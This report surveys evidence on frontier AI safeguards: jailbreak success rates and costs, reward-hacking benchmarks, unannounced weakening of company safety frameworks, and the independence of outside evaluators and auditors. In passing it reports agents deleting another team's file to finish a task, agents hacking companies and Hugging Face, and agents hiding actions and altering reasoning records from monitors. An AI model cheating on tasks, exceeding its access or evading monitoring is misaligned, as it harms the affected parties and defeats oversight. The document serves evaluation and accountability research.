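OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found that only three fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, described a similar discussion with a company he did not name. He said about a third of its responses to more than 300 prompts were harmless, a third were refusals, and the rest steered the user towards something less dangerous. Walsh called this "almost showing off their safeguards", according to FedScoop, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

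OpenAI's figure implies that more than 99% of the responses were acceptable, and it can be correct without contradicting GAO. An attacker needs only one workable plan, however many refusals come first. Several acceptable answers may also add up to something harmful, which a reviewer who grades each answer separately will miss. OpenAI's policy may also permit information that GAO counted as dangerous, since GAO says the information was already available. In any of these cases, a low rate of bad responses is poor evidence that a patient person can't succeed.

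### Measuring how hard it is to break a safeguard

Some outside tests are much easier for safeguards to pass than a determined attempt at misuse would be. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as 13-year-olds planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave what the researchers called "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the test covered more than 700 responses.

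The study defined assistance broadly. It counted ChatGPT offering campus maps to someone asking about school violence as assistance, though anyone can find such maps. Even so, a failure in these tests is stronger evidence that a safeguard is weak than a failure in GAO's tests, because a teenager with no special skill could cause it.

Other researchers have tried to measure how much effort an attacker needs. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A price is more useful than a refusal rate because a reader can compare it with what a real attacker might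 spend.

Claude and ChatGPT had both failed GAO's tests only about three months earlier. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tested newer models and different subjects, and companies may protect more heavily against biological weapons than against ordinary explosives. A safeguard that works in one area is weak evidence that safeguards work in others.

FAR.AI had found that May that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model also still had a publicly known weakness from the previous version. Rates this close to 100% are hard to dispute by questioning the difficulty of the test, though DeepSeek may have strengthened its models since. A Chinese safety group that tested the company's latest model in October found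 better controls than in earlier versions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long experts take to get past safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they had examined. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed rose from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both safeguards failed, so a pass-or-fail test would not have shown this roughly fortyfold increase.

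Gray Swan has since made comparisons of this kind available for many more models. On 1 December 2026 it launched a public record of how models perform on 17 safety benchmarks, with reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, each covering 54 models. The testers use jailbreaks that take one message as well as others that take several. The main score is the chance that a single attempt will succeed, and the newest models with published results scored as follows:

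| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of getting it from GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 12 for Gemini 4 Neon. Attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide to the difference between the models. A successful attempt also doesn't mean the attacker could build the weapon.

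Differences in attackers' skill make an average success rate even harder to interpret. Gray Swan runs public competitions to find new attacks. In the one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people had any success, averaging about 133 successes each. The 2.8% average is therefore higher than most participants' success rate and lower than that of the best attackers, who should matter most to a company worried about determined misuse.

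The tracker also measures how agents behave when the user is honest, which tests of misuse leave out. Its reward-hacking benchmark records how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A filter that blocks questions about weapons would not prevent this kind of cheating.

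Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly, but developers would also struggle to prepare for them. Because Gray Swan runs the same test on every model, readers can compare companies much more fairly than by comparing two model reports.

### Safeguards on models used inside companies

All these tests concern public products, but a developer's staff and software agents may use a model for months before release. At a briefing in Washington in September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI said that such models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan thought this may have contributed to some of that year's incidents, without naming any.

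Both companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies. OpenAI's own report also showed that the monitoring it did have running failed to flag what its agents were doing.

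Chan was speaking to reporters and gave no count of models or companies. Incidents at two companies can't establish how often safeguards are missing across the industry, but they do show that readers can't assume the protections described in a model report were in place before release. Chan suggested that published evaluations might not have reflected how the companies used their models.

Developers have a legitimate reason to turn some safeguards off for testing, because they can't measure a model's full hacking ability if it refuses to hack. Bowen and colleagues had asked for this kind of test. But testers then need other protections, such as a secure test environment and monitoring that can stop the model's actions, and this monitoring can stay on when refusals are turned off.

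It can also be difficult to establish afterwards what happened. A log that shows no bad behaviour is weak evidence that a model behaved well if the model could have edited it. Sam Manning, also of GovAI, said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable".

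OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model rated Critical, as Astra was. But customers can't test whether those safeguards are on, so they have to rely on the company, its staff or an auditor with access to its systems.

### Thin evidence and weak safeguards

A company's safeguards may be good even if it publishes too little to give customers much reason to trust them. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues found no published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards on. When they tested it, the model complied with fewer than 15% of their dangerous requests, a far lower rate than GPT-4o's. The test did not include determined attacks, so it doesn't prove that the safeguards were strong, but it does show that the lack of published results was a poor guide to how the model behaved.

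By contrast, OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it tests its safeguards, and was one of only three companies to earn the Transparency Index's point for disclosing the effect of their safeguards. This openness helped outsiders understand OpenAI's safeguards, but GAO's investigators still got past ChatGPT's protections the following spring.

DeepSeek earned no point for disclosing the effect of its mitigations in 2025, and the safeguards on V4-Pro failed almost every time in 2026. Anyone who had predicted the failure from the missing disclosure would have been right partly by luck, since nine other companies also did not earn that point.

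A hospital or bank choosing a model can reasonably decline to rely on a safeguard that nobody has shown to work, just as it would with an untested fire door. It can do this without knowing whether the safeguard is weak, but it would need to have seen the safeguard fail before telling the public that it is weak.

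## Changes to safety commitments that companies do not announce

Outsiders can hold a company to its safety framework only if they know which promises were in force at the time. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to a coding model (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general test of whether risks were acceptable. Zhu found in *Silent Revision* (2026) that xAI published no account of the change.

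Someone auditing xAI against the June version of its framework would have no reason to ask about the honesty score. An auditor who reads only the current version of a framework will miss unannounced changes, and may conclude that a company has kept all its promises when it has deleted one.

Revising a framework is normal and often sensible, but readers need to be able to tell what a company has changed. METR lists plans for periodic updates among the elements most frameworks share, and Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity.

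### Scoring one version at a time

Most researchers who assess frameworks score the current text. The most thorough of these assessments is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs its own decisions, and each of these four areas counts equally. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may".

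| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
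| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median was 18%. The scores are low, but the researchers deliberately chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach, so 34% is not comparable to a school exam mark. A more useful comparison is with the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Most companies could therefore promise far more than they do without inventing anything new. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could check, and none promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

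The scores measure written promises, not conduct. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, the reverse of their order in the AI Safety Index, because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

A score also goes out of date when the company revises its policy. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Two other companies revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers compared the versions. xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the new version it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had listed the evidence it would use to monitor a model after release, then replaced the list with the general phrase "post-market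 monitoring". The researchers pointed out that without a change log and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

### How Zhu traced the changes

Louis Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured this. Zhu collected 43 versions of the same 12 companies' frameworks, including files that a company had replaced without changing the version number. Zhu also collected nine related documents and whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Seven companies had issued at least two numbered or dated versions, for a total of 19 revisions, and Zhu traced 12 of those revisions in full.

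For each revision, Zhu looked for every commitment from the old version in the new one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. Zhu also recorded new commitments. There were 710 commitments across the 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material only if it affected substance, such as how firm an obligation was or what the company would disclose. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, but renumbering a section wasn't.

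For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the company's own account of the revision would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

- **Announced.** The reader would know. Meta's change log, for example, recorded that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
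- **Partly announced.** The account mentions the commitment, or a specific group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its change log mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" without saying that the reviews would be less frequent.
- **Silent.** The account does not mention even the group.

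From these answers Zhu calculated two versions of the silent revision rate:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

The strict rate gives a company no credit for a vague mention, and the lenient rate gives it full credit.

In Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to version 3.0, the largest in the study, for example, Zhu found 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. The strict rate counts both silent and partly announced changes, so it is (27 + 31) ÷ 86, or 67%. The lenient rate counts only silent changes, so it is 27 ÷ 86, or 31%.

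Anthropic (2026) announced this revision and explained at length why it was separating its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It also described the new risk reports and a new public list of safety goals. It did not mention dropping its promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its basic ones, or dropping the old triggers for a full assessment of a model, such as a fourfold increase in effective computing power. It did give the new schedule, a risk report every three to six months, so Zhu counted the change from triggers to a schedule as partly announced.

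Some of the unannounced changes removed less than they appear to. Anthropic, for instance, kept a weaker version of its security audit commitments in a separate document written to comply with the law. But the announcement did not link the commitments to that document, so readers would have had to know to check it.

### What companies left out

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no silent revision rate. The other eight that Zhu traced gave these results:

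| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
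| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Leaving out xAI makes the industry look better. If Zhu had counted all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent, the pooled rates would have been 71% and 43%. On the other hand, the table also leaves out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked. Zhu traced one of these as a check and found five material changes, all marked. If the other four contained a similar number, including all five revisions would lower the strict rate to about 60%.

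OpenAI weakened a commitment to outside testing without announcing the change. In the first version of its framework, it said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. The second version, from April 2025, leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. The company published a change log with twelve items but did not include this change.

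In September 2025, Google DeepMind confusingly announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, when it had made one of them less precise. That definition set a danger threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The old text gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but the new text refers only to "historical rates".

Longer accounts were not reliably more useful to readers. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was the longest of the eight, at more than 14,000 words, but it fully identified only a third of the changes. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. A redline solves most of the problem because it shows every edit, but it doesn't show which edits matter. For two of the five changes in the redlined revision, Anthropic did not say whether the commitment had become stronger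 or weaker.

Companies can also change a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that a company had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as corrected spellings, but one changed which models Meta's framework covered. Version 1.1 originally applied to models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones available. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced it with a file, also labelled version 1.1, that applied only to models that exceeded them.

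### Whether commitments are getting weaker

Across all 12 revisions, including xAI's, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. This is strong evidence that companies loosen existing commitments more often than they tighten them. The result does not depend on any one company, since the share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company is left out.

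The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings were just under half of all material changes, though nobody has measured whether the new commitments are worth as much as the old ones. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the share from 75% to 70%.

Companies were also less likely to clearly announce weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, though some of these had very few cases. OpenAI, for example, strengthened only two commitments. In Anthropic's version 3.0, the gap was only two percentage points.

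The gap almost disappears on the lenient measure, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies were about as likely to say nothing about a weakening as about a strengthening. But when they weakened a commitment, they were more likely to mention the general subject without saying that the commitment had become weaker.

Zhu also compared revisions before and after 1 January 2026, when a California law requiring large developers to justify material changes took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones, and the lenient rate was 23% and 35%. These rates give no sign that companies became clearer, but the comparison is a poor test of the law because only two companies appear in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

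### How reliable the rates are

Claude did most of the initial coding, deciding which commitments had changed and whether the company had announced it. Zhu individually checked 244 of the 710 results, had the model repeat the coding three times, and then re-examined every commitment where a repeat gave a different answer. Two other versions of Claude separately coded a sample of 50. Zhu was the only human coder, and had also designed the rules and had a hypothesis to test. The coders may therefore have shared blind spots. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes Claude and its framework supplied 165 of the 392 changes in the pooled rates.

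The coders agreed well on whether a change was material, but had more trouble distinguishing announced changes from partly announced ones. On this three-way choice, the two other versions of Claude scored about 0.6 against Zhu's answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because many changes moved from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64% because it treats those two categories alike. The 64% figure is therefore much more robust. A slightly different view of how vague a mention can be would have changed the 30% figure substantially.

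Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If a company rewrites a paragraph without mentioning it, a coder might record one silent change or three, depending on how many promises the coder sees in it. Zhu tested this by counting whole sections of the frameworks instead, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. This method is generous to companies because a section with one announced change counts as announced even if it also contains several silent ones. A reasonable summary is that readers could not fully identify somewhere between half and two-thirds of the material changes.

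No one has made the same measurement for bank rules, privacy policies or safety standards in other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high or whether most organisations describe their own edits this poorly.

The rates also provide no evidence of motive, and an omission from a change log is not enough to prove concealment. The people who write a change log know which themes they meant to revise, and can easily overlook individual promises that changed along the way. This would explain many omissions without any intent to hide them, but it explains less well why weakenings were harder to identify than strengthenings. Zhu thinks that pattern fits organisations that publicise their new safety measures and say less about what they have loosened, but also suggests that the people writing the change log may simply be keen on the new measures.

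Zhu counted only what a company itself published, so some readers could have learned more from other sources. For example, Zhu's rules excluded a detailed personal post about Anthropic's version 3.0 by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it. Excluding it seems fair, since nobody should have to follow an employee's blog to find out what the employer has promised.

### Weaker pledges to pause

Companies made some of the most important changes of the past two years openly. The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels.

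Anthropic has weakened its pause commitment in stages. In its first policy, from 2023, it promised to pause the scaling of its models or delay their release whenever its safety measures could not keep up. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", a change that Zhu classed as silent. It still promised to pause training in some circumstances, but removed that commitment too in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic now says that if it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant.

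Anthropic gave three reasons for the change in February. First, its tests could not show definitively whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results were a weak basis for arguing publicly that everyone should stop. Second, governments had become more interested in competition and growth than in safety. Third, no company might be able to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. According to Gallagher, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

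Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the revision when they first read it but came to see it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not have kept. They also point out that the pledge had always had an escape clause in a footnote. The clause originally applied only in an "extreme emergency", but from the second version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because the admission could trigger a very expensive pause.

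These are good arguments against relying on the old pledge, but they are less convincing as a defence of how Anthropic had presented it. Many people had taken the pledge to be binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them. They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to lower their own standards without adopting anything like the new risk reports. Competition also doesn't explain every change in version 3.0, since a company that can't stop training because of its competitors could still keep a list of capabilities to watch.

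Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and remain more protective than the other developer. It listed this change in its change log. Google DeepMind's framework now lets the company consider how much risk a release would add to what competitors' models already pose. Both companies therefore share Anthropic's basic reason, that holding back alone may achieve little if others go ahead.

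Meta's change is less drastic than it appears in the company's change log. Under the old framework, staff were not to release a high-risk model, but they were also to reduce its risk to a moderate level. The new framework allows release once they have done so, and calls for strong evidence that the protections would withstand attack. Zhu counted this as a mixed change, weaker in one respect and stronger in another.

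The institute's reviewers warned that if every company may relax its standards when a rival does, all the companies could end up with the standards of the weakest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that several of these reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns could well affect how harmful they think the changes are, but anyone can confirm that the changes were made by comparing the old and new frameworks.

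In September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic was evidently prepared to hold back models nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. But the old policy tied a pause to specific safeguards, so an outsider could have asked whether those safeguards were in place before the company resumed.

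## What makes a study or an audit independent

People often call a safety test "independent" simply because someone outside the company ran it. But the outsider may have taken the company's money, worked from its list of questions, or needed its permission to publish. Five questions help to show how independent a study or audit is:

- Who pays for it?
- Who chooses the questions and methods?
- Who controls access to the models, documents and staff?
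- Who decides what the public can read?
- Who could punish the testers for an unwelcome result, for example by refusing them access to the next model?

The basis for calling a study or an audit independent differs widely among the two company indexes, GAO's covert chatbot tests, and the work inside Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| | Transparency Index | AI Safety Index | METR at Anthropic | GAO |
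|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Universities and research funders | The Future of Life Institute's donors | Mainly METR's donors, though Anthropic provides equipment and office space | Congress |
| Who chooses the questions | The researchers | The institute | METR, though it has often started from Anthropic's own reports | GAO, after a senator asked for the study |
| Who controls access | Companies, by choosing what to publish | Companies, by choosing what to publish | Anthropic | Nobody, since GAO used public products |
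| Who decides what to publish | The researchers | The institute | METR, though Anthropic can require some redactions | GAO |
| Who could punish the testers | Companies, by not cooperating next time | Companies, by not cooperating next time | Anthropic, by ending the access | Congress, by cutting the budget |

No company could stop the university researchers from scoring it, and they scored six companies that had not written a report. But if a company answers a question by calling the information proprietary, it loses only a point, and the researchers learn nothing more.

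The Future of Life Institute is just as independent of the companies, but it campaigns on the subject it grades. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that evaluators may hold views about AI as long as those views don't settle the findings in advance. By that standard, the institute has a weakness, because it grades companies on support for its own campaign. Donors seem to be less of a problem, since xAI got an F even though its owner, Elon Musk, has given the institute money in the past.

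GAO is the most independent of the four because a developer can't cut its budget or stop it from publishing. However, its investigators saw only what an ordinary customer would see.

Government auditors don't always get the information they officially request. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an automated system. The agency relied on a contractor, FAST Enterprises, for such data and failed to provide credible, complete and timely information. This delayed later audits.

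### What invited testers give up

Testers who want to see more than a customer can usually need an invitation from the company. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for accepting one. Outside testers used to get only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such testing also reveals little about whether a company's monitoring covers all its models or how staff react when a model misbehaves. Apollo hopes to do more of this work inside companies, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

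METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps that public documents had not revealed. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Companies often give invited testers too little time and access. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Several testers may also have to share one connection to the model with a usage cap, and run out of capacity before they can finish a large test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed these limits on the arrangement being voluntary. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Huo, reporting for NPR that autumn, also found doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

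Cost may make testers more dependent on developers. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Few non-profits could afford a whole set, but a developer with an advanced model could find its own.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic started with METR the following month. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

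EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. That power need not undermine METR's independence, but it would be much more worrying if METR couldn't discuss the redactions publicly. In an earlier review, METR read the full version of an Anthropic document and could then say publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Kalkar and colleagues, citing Reuters, report that evaluators and companies are already in dispute over what gets made public.

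METR has publicly criticised Anthropic before. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. After seeing non-public material as well as the report, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was criticising the argument, and the risk may still have been very low. METR (2026) published both its original review and a version updated to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see what METR thought before the company responded.

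Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to step aside.

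Gyges is more persuasive about authority than about friendship. METR's friendships didn't keep it from publishing a critical review, but nothing obliges Anthropic to keep working with METR after the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

OpenAI has not gone as far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible and their work valuable, but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may still keep that promise.

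### What a full audit would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines a proper audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's claims about safety and security, for example that it ran a certain test before release. The auditor also judges the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, since a company can honestly describe a practice that isn't good enough. The two indexes and GAO's chatbot tests would not count as audits under this definition, because none of them used this kind of access.

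They want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor who studies only the best-known product may correctly find it safe while the company runs a riskier model internally with fewer restrictions. The finding can also go out of date within days if staff loosen a filter or give the model a new tool. Even good safeguards on a public product don't protect against someone who steals the model and runs it without them.

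Audits can differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence a reader can place in the result:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some filters off, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
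| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, and staff across several teams | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Years | All models and training data, any relevant employee, and internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
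| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Deliberate deception, including quite small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor runs private tests but trusts most of what the company says. At level 2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. Only audits at level 2 or above could reliably catch a company that tested ten versions of a model and published the most reassuring score. At level 3, auditors watch training and major decisions as they happen, and at level 4, several teams check the same claims separately.

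Brundage and colleagues say level 1 was the highest level reached in practice at the time, and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. They think level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment begins quickly. METR's access at Anthropic looks deeper than level 1 requires, but the level also depends on how METR uses that access.

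They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the highest levels several million a year. A large developer could easily afford that, but a small one might not. Another obstacle is that experts disagree about whether the science of AI risk is ready for such audits.

Who sets the scope matters as much as the level. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm a company's claims and add expertise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more freedom to choose their own measures and to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected. They also want auditors to be free to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

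### Paying the auditor

Most companies in other industries pay their own auditors, sometimes with disastrous results. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had good reason to keep Enron happy, and was partly checking work it had helped design.

In 2025, an association of evaluators proposed minimum conditions for AI evaluations, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw from a job. Brundage and colleagues agree that pay must not depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough. An auditor on a fixed fee may still favor the company because it wants next year's contract.

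Accountants try to limit this pressure by monitoring how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client, often with a threshold of 10% or 15%. This would be hard to do in AI, where a specialist auditor has only a handful of possible clients. Brundage and colleagues therefore discuss other sources of money, including insurers, a levy on the industry, and a fund run by a regulator. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well these options work, and Brundage and colleagues recommend more research without choosing between them.

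Kalkar and colleagues make a more definite proposal, in which companies would pay into a fund and its administrator would choose the evaluator and pay for completed work whatever the conclusion. A separate arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If the company still withheld something important, the evaluator could report that there was not enough evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by withholding information. The scheme would remove much of the company's power over the evaluator's pay and punishment, but it would give a good deal of power to the administrator and the arbitrator, who would need to be independent themselves.

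### How little companies report about outside tests

Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting of third-party work was sparse and inconsistent at the end of 2025. Some model reports mentioned outside testers only in general terms, and many left out the testers' methods. Google DeepMind often said that outsiders had tested a model but didn't name them, so readers couldn't ask them what they had found or tell whether they were free to answer. Companies usually negotiated a separate confidential contract with each tester, covering access, scope and what the tester could publish.

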